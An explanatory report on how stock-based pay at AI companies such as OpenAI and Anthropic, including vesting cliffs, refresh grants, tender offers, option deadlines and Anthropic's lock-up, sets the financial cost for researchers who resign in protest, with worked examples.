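# Unvested equity and retention grants as a cost of protest resignation

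## How AI companies pay in stock, and what a resignation can cost

In a protest resignation, an employee leaves a job because they object to the employer's conduct, and says so. People have long resigned in protest from governments, newspapers and engineering firms, and usually the main thing they gave up was a salary. Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems can lose far more. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay their researchers largely in company stock. Employees earn that stock over several years, can often sell it only at certain times, and lose part of it when they leave. A researcher who comes to think the company is taking unacceptable risks may therefore have to give up millions of dollars to leave.

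Few people outside an AI company know in detail how it tests its systems, so outsiders tend to treat a researcher's departure, or the absence of departures, as evidence about safety. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much money a researcher would lose by leaving.

### The parts of a researcher's pay

Salary is often not the largest part of pay at AI companies. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that salaries for many roles at the company start above $200,000. Compared with the average stock compensation, salary may be a small part of an employee's total pay.

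Most of the rest comes as grants, which are promises of company stock or of rights to it. The company makes the first grant at hiring, and the stock vests, or becomes the employee's own, gradually over a period of service, commonly four years. Often nothing vests during an opening stretch called the cliff. Whatever has not yet vested is unvested equity. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists can get grants of $2 million to $4 million at a start-up in about its fourth major funding round. Fore suggests that OpenAI's best-paid staff probably get more than the company's average.

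Employees who stay usually also receive refresh grants, each with its own vesting schedule. Someone in their third year may hold three overlapping grants, one nearly vested and another that has barely begun to vest. As a result, there is rarely a date when an employee can leave without forfeiting unvested stock.

Bonuses make up the rest. Some reward performance, and others are retention bonuses, which the company pays in cash or stock only if the employee stays until a stated date.

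Start-ups pay in stock to conserve cash and to give staff an incentive to stay until a sale or listing makes the stock valuable (Firoz, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*). The practice is common across Silicon Valley, and nobody designed it with safety researchers in mind.

### Options, restricted stock units and profit participation units

"Stock" is a loose word for several instruments, and a leaver's position differs somewhat from one to the next.

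An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. An option with an exercise price of $3 is worth $80 if exercised when the share trades at $83, and nothing if exercised when the share trades at $2. Options therefore favour people who joined when the share price was low. To turn a vested option into a share, the holder must exercise it and pay the exercise price, and many option plans give former employees only a few months to do this.

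A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a company's promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. The usual condition is that the employee stays for a set period, though private companies often add a second, such as a stock market listing. The holder pays no exercise price, so an RSU has value as long as the share does.

For years, OpenAI granted employees profit participation units, its own alternative to stock. Each unit gave its holder a claim on a portion of the company's future profits instead of a share in the company, which suited a business that had capped its investors' returns. The units vested over time, like stock. OpenAI replaced them with ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025, but the best-known dispute over what a departing AI researcher could keep involved these units.

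### What counts as a protest resignation

By definition, a protest resignation requires both an objection and a statement of it. This excludes people who quit to rest or start a company, and people who quit over safety but keep quiet about why. Those who keep quiet lose the same unvested stock as a colleague who publishes a letter, but outsiders learn nothing from their departure.

Leaving for a rival can look like resigning in protest but cost the researcher much less, because a rival that wants the researcher badly enough can offer a new grant to replace the forfeited stock. The value of that stock is then a figure to bargain with and hardly a sacrifice. A researcher may also denounce one laboratory and join another the next month. That is still a protest resignation, but the sum lost is weak evidence of conviction unless one also knows the sum gained.

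An employee who is dismissed normally loses unvested stock, just as one who resigns does, so a researcher who objects loudly without resigning may lose it anyway. Whistleblowers who report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, the board or the press while still employed continue to vest stock for as long as they keep the job. This makes whistleblowing cheaper on paper than resigning, though the main risk is retaliation.

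Real cases do not always fit into one category. A researcher may wait for a vesting date and then resign, or resign at once and speak out a year later, after selling some shares. Both eventually protest, but at different financial costs and after different delays.

### Three ways to lose stock, and two things that are not losses

Leaving can cost a researcher stock in three separate ways.

- **Unvested stock.** The leaver forfeits it, normally all of it, whatever the reason for going. No one at the company has to decide anything or punish anyone, because the promise was conditional on service and the service has stopped.
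- **Vested stock that is hard to sell.** The leaver still owns it. But the shares of a private company have no open market, and after a listing a lock-up may bar insiders from selling for months, so a person can be rich on paper and short of money for rent, tax or a lawyer.
- **Vested stock with a new condition attached.** Here the employee has already earned the stock, and the company makes keeping it, or being allowed to sell it, depend on signing something, such as a promise not to criticise the company.

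These differences matter for judging a company's conduct. Forfeiting unvested stock makes leaving expensive, but employees lose the same amount whether they criticize the company or leave silently. With a condition on vested stock, leaving may cost nothing, but former employees can lose money if they speak out afterwards. Stock that is hard to sell falls somewhere between, since former employees keep it but must wait or rely on the company's goodwill to turn it into money.

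People who leave also miss out on later grants and any further rise in the share price. These are often the largest sums people mention when they discuss what somebody "gave up", but they are not forfeitures. The company had not promised the later grants and might have made smaller ones or none, and nobody knew the share price would rise.

For example, a researcher might join with a $1 million grant of 40,000 RSUs, priced at $25 a share and vesting evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, when a share is worth $75, she keeps 20,000 shares worth $1.5 million and forfeits 20,000 worth the same. That loss already includes the past rise in price, since the unvested half would have been worth $500,000 at the old price. If the share price then doubles to $150, the stock she gave up was still worth $1.5 million, not $3 million, on the day she decided, and the 20,000 shares she kept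 have also doubled in value if she hasn't sold them.

A researcher deciding whether to resign would still weigh future grants, like future salary, against what another job would pay. Those grants are part of the opportunity cost of leaving, which is real but smaller if the next job is a good one. That cost is uncertain, whereas forfeited stock can be counted on the day of the resignation.

### The sums at Anthropic

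Anthropic's stock market listing made information about these holdings public. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading on Nasdaq began the next day. Existing holders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and the company sold the rest, so the offering itself turned little of the staff's stock into cash.

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that at $83 a share the company was worth $1.5 trillion and its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which would be worth only $1.1 trillion at that price. The higher valuation presumably also counts shares that could still be issued through options, RSUs and convertible notes.

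EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) breaks down the $232 billion figure. The final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under RSUs. Multiplying both by $83 a share gives the total, before tax and before the roughly $5.2 billion employees would have to pay to exercise the options. Using the registration forms, Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) counts slightly more shares in non-option awards, over 1.1 billion, and puts the total at nearly $250 billion.

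The $232 billion total includes about $85 billion (37%) in RSUs whose holders, according to EconoTimes, had not yet met the service condition on the day of the listing. They would have forfeited those units by resigning that day. The options are a mix of vested and unvested in unknown proportion, so the amount at risk across the workforce was between $85 billion and $232 billion. It was surely below the top of that range, since many of the options must be old enough to have vested.

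The employee pool almost certainly excludes the founders' stakes. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives a combined figure of $433 billion for employees and the seven co-founders, at the first day's closing price of $97.17. At the offer price of $83, that would be about $370 billion. The founders' stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each at that price, or about $139 billion in all. Subtracting them leaves $231 billion, which matches the employee pool to within rounding.

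The $232 billion excludes shares that employees already own outright, from exercised options or settled RSUs, so it understates what the staff own. It also overstates what they would lose by leaving. Some of the options may belong to people who have already left, in which case dividing the total by the current headcount would slightly overstate the average per employee.

### Why the average misleads

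Few recent hires are likely to receive $44 million. Firoz notes that Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of those on the payroll in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. But the average exercise price of the outstanding options was $2.91, so a large share of them must have been granted when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that "being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior".

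Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees had holdings above $1 million, about 2,800 above $10 million and about 600 above $100 million. The median employee would then hold more than $10 million, though probably not much more, since only about 150 people rank between that employee and the $10 million line. The 2,500 or so employees below the line could together hold at most $25 billion, about a tenth of the pool. These figures are modelled because the prospectus does not break the awards down by person. When the rocket company SpaceX listed in June 2026, about 4,400 of its 22,000 workers became millionaires, or a fifth of its staff, compared with an estimated 96% at Anthropic.

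The cost of resigning depends more on how much of a holding is unvested than on its size, which puts recent hires in a more awkward position. An employee who joined in 2022 and holds $100 million in stock may have vested in most of it already and can leave with a fortune. A researcher who joined in the spring of 2026 with a $4 million grant has vested in little or none of it and would leave with almost nothing. Because of refresh grants, the early employee could well forfeit more money, but it would be a far smaller share of that person's wealth.

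The amount an employee forfeits by resigning also depends on the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, closed at $97.17, and ended the second day at $88.30. A researcher with 100,000 unvested RSUs would have forfeited $11.2 million by resigning when trading opened, or $8.8 million by resigning at the end of the second day.

### OpenAI

No matching total exists for OpenAI. The company had filed for a listing by October 2026, but confidentially, so there was no public count of awards to multiply by a share price. The nearest figure, cited in Fore's title and originally from the Wall Street Journal, is average stock pay of $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. The total was about $6 billion, or 46% of the company's revenue. The average was around six times what Google paid per employee, adjusted for inflation, when it went public.

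The $1.5 million is one year's pay, while the $44 million is several years of awards, valued at a price that had risen enormously since most of them were made. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's staff have little at stake. An October 2025 tender offer, a sale that the company arranged for its staff, gives a better hint of what they hold. About 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of $11 million each, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report. Around 75 of them reached the $30 million limit on individual sales and may have held much more. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion at the time and has since risen to $852 billion.

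## Unvested grants and cliffs: how much is lost on a given day

Anyone who knows a researcher's grants and the current share price can work out how much unvested stock she would forfeit by resigning today. For each grant, take the number of shares, multiply by the fraction that has not yet vested, and multiply again by today's price. Then add up the results:

Loss = P × (N₁u₁ + N₂u₂ + N₃u₃ + …)

P is today's share price, N₁ is the number of shares in the first grant, u₁ is the fraction of that grant still unvested, and so on through the later grants. For options, the share price minus the exercise price, or zero if that is negative, takes the place of P. The average exercise price of Anthropic's options is so low that forfeiting a typical unvested option costs almost as much as forfeiting an RSU.

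The share price at hiring does not appear in the formula. It matters only when the company converts a sum of money into a number of shares. In an example from *Understanding Google's Compensation*, a $40,000 award becomes 100 stock units at the previous month's average share price of $400. Tomlinson's *Things I've Learned About RSUs* reports that Facebook, now Meta, did the same for an engineer who joined in May 2021. After the conversion, the number of shares stays the same, and the value of the grant rises and falls with the share price.

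The unvested part of a grant shrinks only on vesting dates. According to *facebook salary negotiation*, a guide from Rora, a firm that coaches job candidates, Meta's stock usually vests every three months, while Google's vests monthly for starting grants above $160,000. Someone on a quarterly schedule who resigns the day before a vesting date therefore forfeits three months' worth of stock that she would have kept by resigning a day later.

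### A worked example

This example uses an invented researcher whose grant is at the top of the range that Fore reports for research scientists at a well-funded start-up. She joins an AI company with 160,000 RSUs priced at $25 each, worth $4 million in total, which vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years. Over the next 18 months the share price rises fivefold to $125, making the grant worth $20 million. Rises on this scale do happen; The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the investment firm Accel's stake in Anthropic had more than quadrupled in months.

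After 18 months, six of her sixteen instalments have vested, worth $7.5 million. If she left now, she would lose the other ten, worth $12.5 million. That is about three times the $4 million she had to lose on her first day, even though more than a third of the grant has vested. If the share price had stayed at $25, she would lose only $2.5 million, so the other $10 million comes from the rise in price.

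The rise has also lifted her pay far above the going rate for her work. The company promised her about $1 million of stock a year, which is worth $5 million a year at the new price. A colleague with the same skills who joins today on a $4 million grant would get 32,000 RSUs, vesting at $1 million a year. The researcher would probably struggle to find another job that paid as well as staying, unless the new employer compensated her for the old grant.

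If she waits one more quarter, another 10,000 shares vest and she keeps $1.25 million that she would lose by resigning now. She'll face the same choice every quarter until the grant runs out, 30 months from now. The total she would forfeit falls to $11.25 million after one quarter and $10 million after two, but the reward for staying another quarter remains $1.25 million. Someone who always plans to resign after the next vesting date can end up staying for the whole grant without ever deciding to.

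Waiting does not always reduce the amount she would lose by leaving. If the share price rises by more than about 11% during the quarter, she has at least $1.25 million in newly vested stock at the end, but the nine instalments left are worth more than the ten she had at the start.

The calculation leaves out her reason for wanting to go. If she believes the company's work is dangerous, staying another quarter means continuing to contribute to it and keeping her objection from the public. She has to weigh that against the $1.25 million herself.

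### Why refresh grants leave no free date

If the researcher had only the one grant, she could leave four years after joining without forfeiting any stock. Refresh grants prevent this. According to Taro, a career site for software engineers, Meta adds a new grant with each performance cycle, and each vests quarterly over four years with no cliff.

Suppose the hypothetical researcher also gets a refresh grant of 32,000 RSUs, worth $4 million at $125 a share, on each anniversary of joining. If she resigned at 18 months, the first grant would add $3.5 million to her loss, bringing it to $16 million.

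The last of her hiring grant vests on her fourth anniversary. If the price is still $125, she has $1 million unvested from the first refresh grant, $2 million from the second and $3 million from the third, for a total of $6 million. The fourth refresh grant arrives the same day and raises the total to $10 million. Over the next year it falls back to $6 million, until the next grant restores it. As long as the price holds and the grants keep coming, she always has at least $6 million to lose. Waiting one more quarter still earns her $1 million in vested stock, not much less than under the original grant.

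An employee whose managers consider her a nuisance might get smaller refresh grants, and would then lose less by resigning a few years later.

### Tax and falling prices

The $12.5 million is before tax. In the United States, holders of RSUs in a listed company owe income tax on the shares' full value when they vest. Meta employees can choose to have between 22% and 37% withheld for federal tax, according to Avier Advisors' *Meta Employee Benefits*. At a 37% rate, the researcher would be giving up about $7.9 million after federal tax, and one more quarter would earn her about $790,000. State income tax would reduce both figures. She would also owe tax on pay from another job, so tax doesn't by itself favor staying or leaving. But the after-tax sum better shows what she could do with the money.

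The share price could also fall before the stock vests. Multiplying her unvested shares by today's price gives their value if she could sell them now, which she can't. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months after its listing, reducing the value of the shares employees had kept.

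Share prices can change a lot even within a day. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's first day of trading, the shares fell from a high 34% above the offer price to a close about 17% above it. An unvested holding worth $12.5 million at the offer price would have lost about $2.1 million in value between that high and the close, more than the researcher in the example would save by waiting a quarter.

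Because of this risk, a cautious person might value her unvested stock below the market price, particularly if most of her savings are in the same company. An optimist about AI might value it above the market price. The formula uses the market price, so it gives the same loss for two researchers with identical grants, even if one values the stock at less and the other at more.

Resigning costs less when the share price falls. If the researcher's shares dropped back to $25, she would forfeit $2.5 million by leaving at 18 months instead of $12.5 million. The financial cost of resigning in protest is therefore highest when investors value the company most highly, which may also be when it is expanding fastest and a warning would be most useful.

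### Gross and net loss

The formula gives the gross loss, which is the value of the stock the researcher forfeits. The net loss is that value minus whatever she can negotiate from a new employer to make up for it, such as a replacement grant.

*The Pulse*, part of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter for software engineers, describes one such negotiation. Meta had moved a senior engineer to a data-labelling team against their wishes. The engineer got an offer from Google for less than their current pay, decided to leave anyway, and told their manager. Meta had not usually made counteroffers to engineers who resigned, but the manager offered a large one-off stock grant vesting over three years, in effect a retention bonus. The engineer then took this offer to Google. The dispute was about a job assignment rather than safety, but it shows how resigning can change the sums involved. Meta's grant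 would have increased the engineer's gross loss from leaving later, and it also gave the engineer an argument for a better offer from Google.

Even a replacement grant of equal value may not fully make up for the loss. Suppose a rival offers the invented researcher a new $12.5 million grant that vests over four years. Her old stock would have vested over the next 30 months, at $5 million a year. The new grant pays about $3.1 million a year and takes 18 months longer to vest. If she falls out with the rival too and leaves after a year, she keeps only a quarter of it. If the new grant has a cliff, she would get nothing from it for the first few months.

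Nonprofits and universities have no comparable stock to offer. If the researcher moves to one of them, she loses the full $12.5 million and will probably take a salary cut too. If she resigns without another job, she also loses her salary until she finds one. Resigning on a given day could therefore cost her almost nothing or more than $12.5 million, depending on where she goes next.

How much a researcher ultimately loses by resigning depends partly on what she objects to. If she thinks her employer is careless but trusts a competitor, she can move there and may recover most of what she forfeited. A researcher who thinks no company should be building such systems can't accept a competitor's offer without undercutting her own argument, so her broader objection leaves her fewer ways to recover the money.

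### What a cliff adds

Under the usual start-up schedule described in Holloway's *How Equity Is Granted*, nothing vests for the first 12 months, a quarter of the grant vests at month 12, and another forty-eighth vests each month after that. Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, says in its guide *Vesting* that a four-year grant with a one-year cliff is still usual at venture-backed companies.

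Suppose the invented researcher's grant rises fivefold to $20 million within her first year, and the stock vests monthly instead of quarterly. Under a one-year cliff, she forfeits all $20 million if she leaves after 11 months, but keeps $5 million if she stays one more month. Without the cliff, she could leave after 11 months with eleven forty-eighths of the grant, about $4.6 million, and forfeit about $15.4 million.

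A cliff gives a new employee an unusually strong reason to wait for one date. In the eleventh month, staying a few more weeks is worth $5 million. Without the cliff, each month of service would be worth about $417,000.

AVC's *Cliff Vesting* favours cliffs because some hires are mistakes, whether the employee's or the company's, and a cliff means the company gives no stock to someone whose job ends quickly. Holloway considers cliffs reasonably fair when they work well, but warns that companies can abuse them. The problem for protest resignation is that an employee who leaves before the cliff over a serious objection gets no stock, just like one who was a bad match.

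### How the cliff shrank

Cliffs were already disappearing from large technology companies before competition for AI researchers intensified. In 2021, Varnham O'Regan and Krouse, in *The Information's Tech Pay Survey Shows Power Shift to Employees*, found that the one-year cliff was becoming less common, and more than a fifth of respondents said their stock began to vest sooner. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Equity 101 for Software Engineers at Big Tech and Startups* names Google, Facebook, Spotify, Pinterest, Uber and DoorDash among the publicly traded companies whose stock starts vesting immediately. It describes the one-year cliff at private companies as typical and usually not negotiable.

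OpenAI, a private company, cut its cliff from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report from unnamed sources. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had made what the report called a similar change that summer, but it is unclear whether xAI shortened its cliff or abolished it.

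Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, justified the change to staff by saying it would encourage new employees to take risks without fearing that the company would let them go before they got their first stock. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, and Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, both attribute the change to competition for talent. Walker doubts that start-ups in general will follow.

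Both explanations could be true. Competition better explains why OpenAI acted twice within a year and why xAI moved in between, since the fear of early dismissal was nothing new. OpenAI also gave up a way to keep its newest staff when it dropped the cliff, presumably because it expected to gain more recruits than it would lose.

Anthropic still had a cliff in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned after four months. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay six months before any stock vested. This is one former employee's account, though he had good reason to know the rule.

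Google's practice is the best available guide to grants at its subsidiary Google DeepMind, though some researchers may well have negotiated their own terms. Google's stock vests without a cliff, and more of it vests early. Fearless Salary Negotiation's *Big Tech negotiation* gives the schedule as 33% in each of the first two years, 22% in the third and 12% in the fourth. It also says that most large technology companies use a cliff, which is hard to reconcile with The Pragmatic Engineer's list. The list is better evidence for Google and Meta because it names them. Meta's standard grant vests in equal quarterly instalments from the start.

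### What a shorter cliff changes for a would-be protester

The table shows how much of the invented $20 million grant the researcher would keep under each of these schedules if she resigned after four, 11 or 18 months. She would forfeit the rest. The figures assume that the grant is worth $20 million on each date and that Google's stock vests monthly within each year.

| Vesting schedule | Keeps after 4 months | Keeps after 11 months | Keeps after 18 months |
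|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, one-year cliff | nothing | nothing | $7.50 million |
| Monthly, six-month cliff | nothing | $4.58 million | $7.50 million |
| Monthly, no cliff | $1.67 million | $4.58 million | $7.50 million |
| Quarterly, no cliff (Meta) | $1.25 million | $3.75 million | $7.50 million |
| Monthly, no cliff, more in early years (Google) | $2.20 million | $6.05 million | $9.90 million |

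Removing a cliff helps only people who leave before it would have ended. By 18 months, the researcher would lose the same amount under any of the first four schedules, and less under Google's because more of the grant vests early.

Many employees are in that early period at any one time because companies such as Anthropic have been hiring quickly. Without a cliff, a new employee who discovers something alarming can leave with at least some stock, and she has no large payment on a fixed date to wait for.

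Vesting without a cliff also gives some protection to employees who object without resigning. Someone who loses her job in her fifth month for challenging her managers keeps the stock that has vested, whereas under a one-year cliff she would normally keep none. Simo's argument about taking risks applies here too, although there is no sign that OpenAI had internal critics in mind.

Abolishing a one-year cliff saves the researcher only a modest share of the whole grant, however. If she resigns after four months, she loses about $18.3 million instead of $20 million. If she resigns after 11 months, she loses about $15.4 million, which is still more than three-quarters of the grant. She must still work four years to earn all of it, and the next vesting date and refresh grants still give her reason to stay.

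Without a cliff, a researcher who resigns early is also more likely to leave owning shares, though she may not be able to sell them yet.

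## Vested stock that cannot freely be sold

Researchers who resign keep the stock that has already vested, but they may have to wait months or years to sell it. Resigning usually doesn't cause this wait, because colleagues who stay have to wait just as long. If a company makes everyone wait until March to sell, a researcher who resigns in January can sell on the same day as one who keeps her job.

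A limit on selling vested stock raises the cost of resigning if the person who resigns needs cash to live on. It also raises the cost if the company lets former employees sell only on worse terms than current ones, such as a lower cap, a later date or a deadline that applies only to leavers.

Suppose a researcher has $3 million in vested stock that she can't sell for nine months, and $40,000 in the bank. While she stays, her salary pays the rent and the wait matters little. If she resigns without another job, the $40,000 has to cover nine months of rent, health insurance and perhaps a lawyer. She may not be able to borrow against the stock either, since private companies often forbid shareholders to pledge their shares. The same restriction would matter much less to a colleague who resigned with $500,000 in savings.

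### Company consent and tender offers

A shareholder in a private company has to find her own buyer, and the company can usually refuse the transfer or buy the shares itself at the price the buyer offered. These powers apply to both current and former employees, and companies have ordinary reasons for wanting them, such as keeping competitors from becoming shareholders. But a company that decides case by case could approve a loyal employee's sale and refuse a critic's, and the critic would struggle to prove the reason.

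Employees of the large AI companies have mostly sold their shares through tender offers. The company arranges the buyers, or buys the shares itself, and sets the price, who may take part and how much each person may sell. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, bringing its employees more than $9 billion. That is about one sale every seven or eight months. The October 2025 sale alone raised $6.6 billion, so the others must have been far smaller, perhaps averaging a few hundred million dollars each.

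Sales of this size are rare. Wilson also cites Carta's figure of about $1.7 billion for all share sales by staff of private companies in 2025. That figure evidently leaves out OpenAI, whose October sale was nearly four times as large. At most start-ups, an employee who resigns with vested stock may have no chance to sell it until the company goes public or is sold.

### How OpenAI has treated former employees

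In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from its tender offers and had set lower sales limits for them than for current staff. Resigning could therefore cost employees money even on vested units, because those who left could sell fewer units than colleagues who held the same number and stayed, or none. The power to exclude them also gave former employees a reason to stay on good terms with the company. After the complaints became public, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would have the same sales limits.

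The October 2025 sale capped each seller at $30 million and, according to 36氪, required sellers to have held their stock for at least two years. About 75 people reached the cap, selling about $2.25 billion in total. The other 525 sold an average of about $8.3 million each, so the cap did not limit most sellers. Someone with $8 million to sell could have resigned the day after the sale and lived on the money for decades.

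The holding rule mattered more to newer staff. 36氪 concludes that it kept everyone who joined after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 from selling. That is right if the two years ran from the date of vesting, because the one-year cliff then usual at OpenAI would make about October 2022 the last eligible hiring date. If they ran from the date of the grant, an employee hired as late as October 2023 could have sold some equity.

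A holding rule adds nothing to the cost of resigning if the holding period continues after the employee leaves. A researcher who resigned after 18 months would meet a two-year requirement on the same date as a colleague who started when she did and stayed. She would still have to find another income in the meantime, and recent hires, who are the most likely to be in this position, have had the least time to save.

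OpenAI held another sale in August 2026. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, reports that the company offered to buy back about $7 billion of stock when it was valued at $852 billion. Wilson had reported in June that OpenAI was planning a sale based on a valuation of $730 billion before new money. The higher figure probably includes what investors had just put in, which would explain the difference.

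Rahmoune, citing Bloomberg, reports that the August offer went to former employees as well as current ones. This fits OpenAI's 2024 promise, but a company could invite former employees and still treat them unequally by setting them a lower cap or filling current employees' orders first.

Even when former employees are offered the same terms as current ones, they depend on OpenAI to hold a sale, and a promise about how it will run the next one doesn't oblige it to hold one. Current employees depend on the same decision but have more influence over it. Wilson quotes Javier Avalos, who runs the data firm Caplight, on the pressure on companies to let fully vested employees sell. That pressure comes largely from the risk that staff will quit, a threat former employees can no longer make.

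### Anthropic's sales before its listing

Anthropic arranged fewer sales than OpenAI. Wilson dates its first buyback to May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion, and its second to early 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion. He reports that both companies let former staff sell alongside current staff. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in June 2025 would therefore have waited more than six months for her next chance to sell.

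She would have made much more money by waiting. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price in November 2026, about 19 times the valuation at the first buyback and three times the valuation at the second. The price of a single share rose by less than that because the company issued new shares in the meantime. Still, a person who had to sell in May 2025 to pay for a resignation gave up most of what the stock would later be worth. She sold then because she needed cash, not because the company took anything from her. A richer colleague could have resigned on the same day and kept the shares.

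### Deadlines for leavers to exercise options

Option deadlines, by contrast, apply only to people who leave. An employee who stays can hold a vested option for years, often up to ten, and exercise it when there is a market for the shares. One who leaves commonly has 90 days to exercise it. If she doesn't pay the exercise price by then, the option lapses and she loses stock she had already earned.

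The 90 days come from American tax law. Many start-ups grant incentive stock options, which qualify for lower tax but lose that status if the holder exercises them more than three months after leaving. The law does not require the options themselves to lapse, and some companies give leavers several years to exercise them, with the higher tax applying after the first three months.

For early staff, the tax on exercising options is larger than the exercise price. A leaver with 100,000 vested options at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91 would pay $291,000 to exercise them. If the shares were then worth $83 each, her gain would be about $8 million, and on ordinary options the United States taxes that gain as income in the year of exercise. At a 37% federal rate, the tax is nearly $3 million, so she would need about $3.25 million in total to keep shares worth $8.3 million. Incentive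 options are taxed differently, but exercising them can also trigger a large alternative minimum tax bill for the same year.

A later hire with an exercise price of $40 has a harder choice. Her 100,000 options cost $4 million to exercise, and tax on the gain adds about $1.6 million. She has to find $5.6 million within 90 days for shares that are worth $8.3 million on paper and might fall before she can sell them.

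At a listed company, an employee who leaves can normally exercise her options and sell the shares on the same day, using the proceeds to pay the exercise price and the tax. At a private company she can't, unless a tender offer falls within her 90-day exercise window or the company lets her pay in shares. Of all the limits on selling, a short exercise deadline at a private company is the clearest cost of resigning, because only people who leave and can't raise the money lose vested stock to it.

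RSUs and OpenAI's old profit participation units have no exercise price, so a leaver doesn't face this bill.

### Tax that falls due before any sale

Income tax on RSUs falls due when the company delivers the shares, whether or not the holder can sell them. Wilson notes that staff at companies that stay private for years may owe tax on stock before they can sell any of it to pay.

The second condition that private companies often attach to RSUs avoids this problem, because the company delivers the shares, and the tax falls due, only when the company lists or is acquired. An employee who leaves after meeting the service condition normally keeps her units and waits with her former colleagues. Her units, like theirs, may expire if the listing takes too long.

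Years of tax then come due at once when the company lists, sometimes during a lock-up. Suppose a share is worth $100 on delivery and $60 on the first day the holder may sell. At a 37% rate, she owes $37 of tax on stock now worth $60. Companies commonly withhold some of the shares at delivery to pay the tax, so the holder doesn't need cash but receives fewer shares.

This problem affects both current and former employees. A person with a large salary can more easily pay the difference if the company withholds too little tax, which may well happen if her income puts her in the top tax bracket.

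### Anthropic's lock-up

After a company lists, shareholders no longer need its consent or a tender offer to sell their shares, but a lock-up usually delays sales. The company and its banks impose the lock-up so that insiders don't flood the market with shares in the first weeks. Lock-ups commonly last around six months and often bar all sales until they end.

Anthropic chose a longer lock-up that let employees sell some stock early. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was weighing lock-ups longer than usual. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that, under the final terms, non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and a further 35% after the company published its 2026 results. They can sell the remaining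 55% only in later releases.

The table gives the schedule that MarketWatch took from the final prospectus. The number of shares in each row is a maximum.

| Date | Shares released | Whose shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | Apparently investors and business partners |
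| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Apparently investors and business partners |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Apparently investors and business partners |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Apparently investors and business partners |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Includes the further 35% for non-founder employees |
| In steps after each later earnings report, over about a year | The rest | All remaining holders |

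The entries for December to February are an inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes them as releases of "other restricted shares", separate from staff shares. These releases also include Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says belong mainly to strategic business partners. If this reading is right, an employee who sold her 10% in November could not sell any more until the annual results came out in 2027.

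The first release treats former employees the same as current ones, since MarketWatch and EconoTimes both list them in the same group. The group could sell no more than 10% of its locked-up stock, and other conditions applied. Fore mentions only employees when describing the next 35%, but it would be odd for the company to include former employees in one release and exclude them from the next. Going by the published terms, then, Anthropic's lock-up does not penalise resignation. A researcher who left in October 2026 and one who was still employed could each sell a tenth of their stock on 19 November.

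How long someone could live on that tenth depends on the size of the holding. Someone with $10 million in vested stock could raise about $1 million before tax, enough to live on for years, while someone with $500,000 could raise $50,000, which might last a few months in San Francisco. The lock-up is therefore most likely to delay resignations among recent hires.

The founders faced stricter terms than staff. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, reports that the seven founders filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares, about $280 million each. At the listing price, that is nearly all of the 24 million shares that existing holders sold in the offering. Each founder's sale was only about 1.4% of their stake, whereas staff could sell 10%. The founders may sell up to 29% more after first-quarter results, presumably those for 2027, which would be later than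 staff can sell their further 35%.

Holders of locked-up shares risk a fall in the price before they can sell. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, gives Anthropic's closing price as $82.79 on 25 November and $111.78 on 2 December, a rise of 35% in a week. Lee attributes such swings partly to the small number of shares in circulation, about 8.6% of the total. Suppose a former employee had 100,000 vested shares and sold 10,000 on the first day. Her other 90,000 were worth $7.5 million on 25 November and $10.1 million on 2 December, but she couldn't sell any of them on either date.

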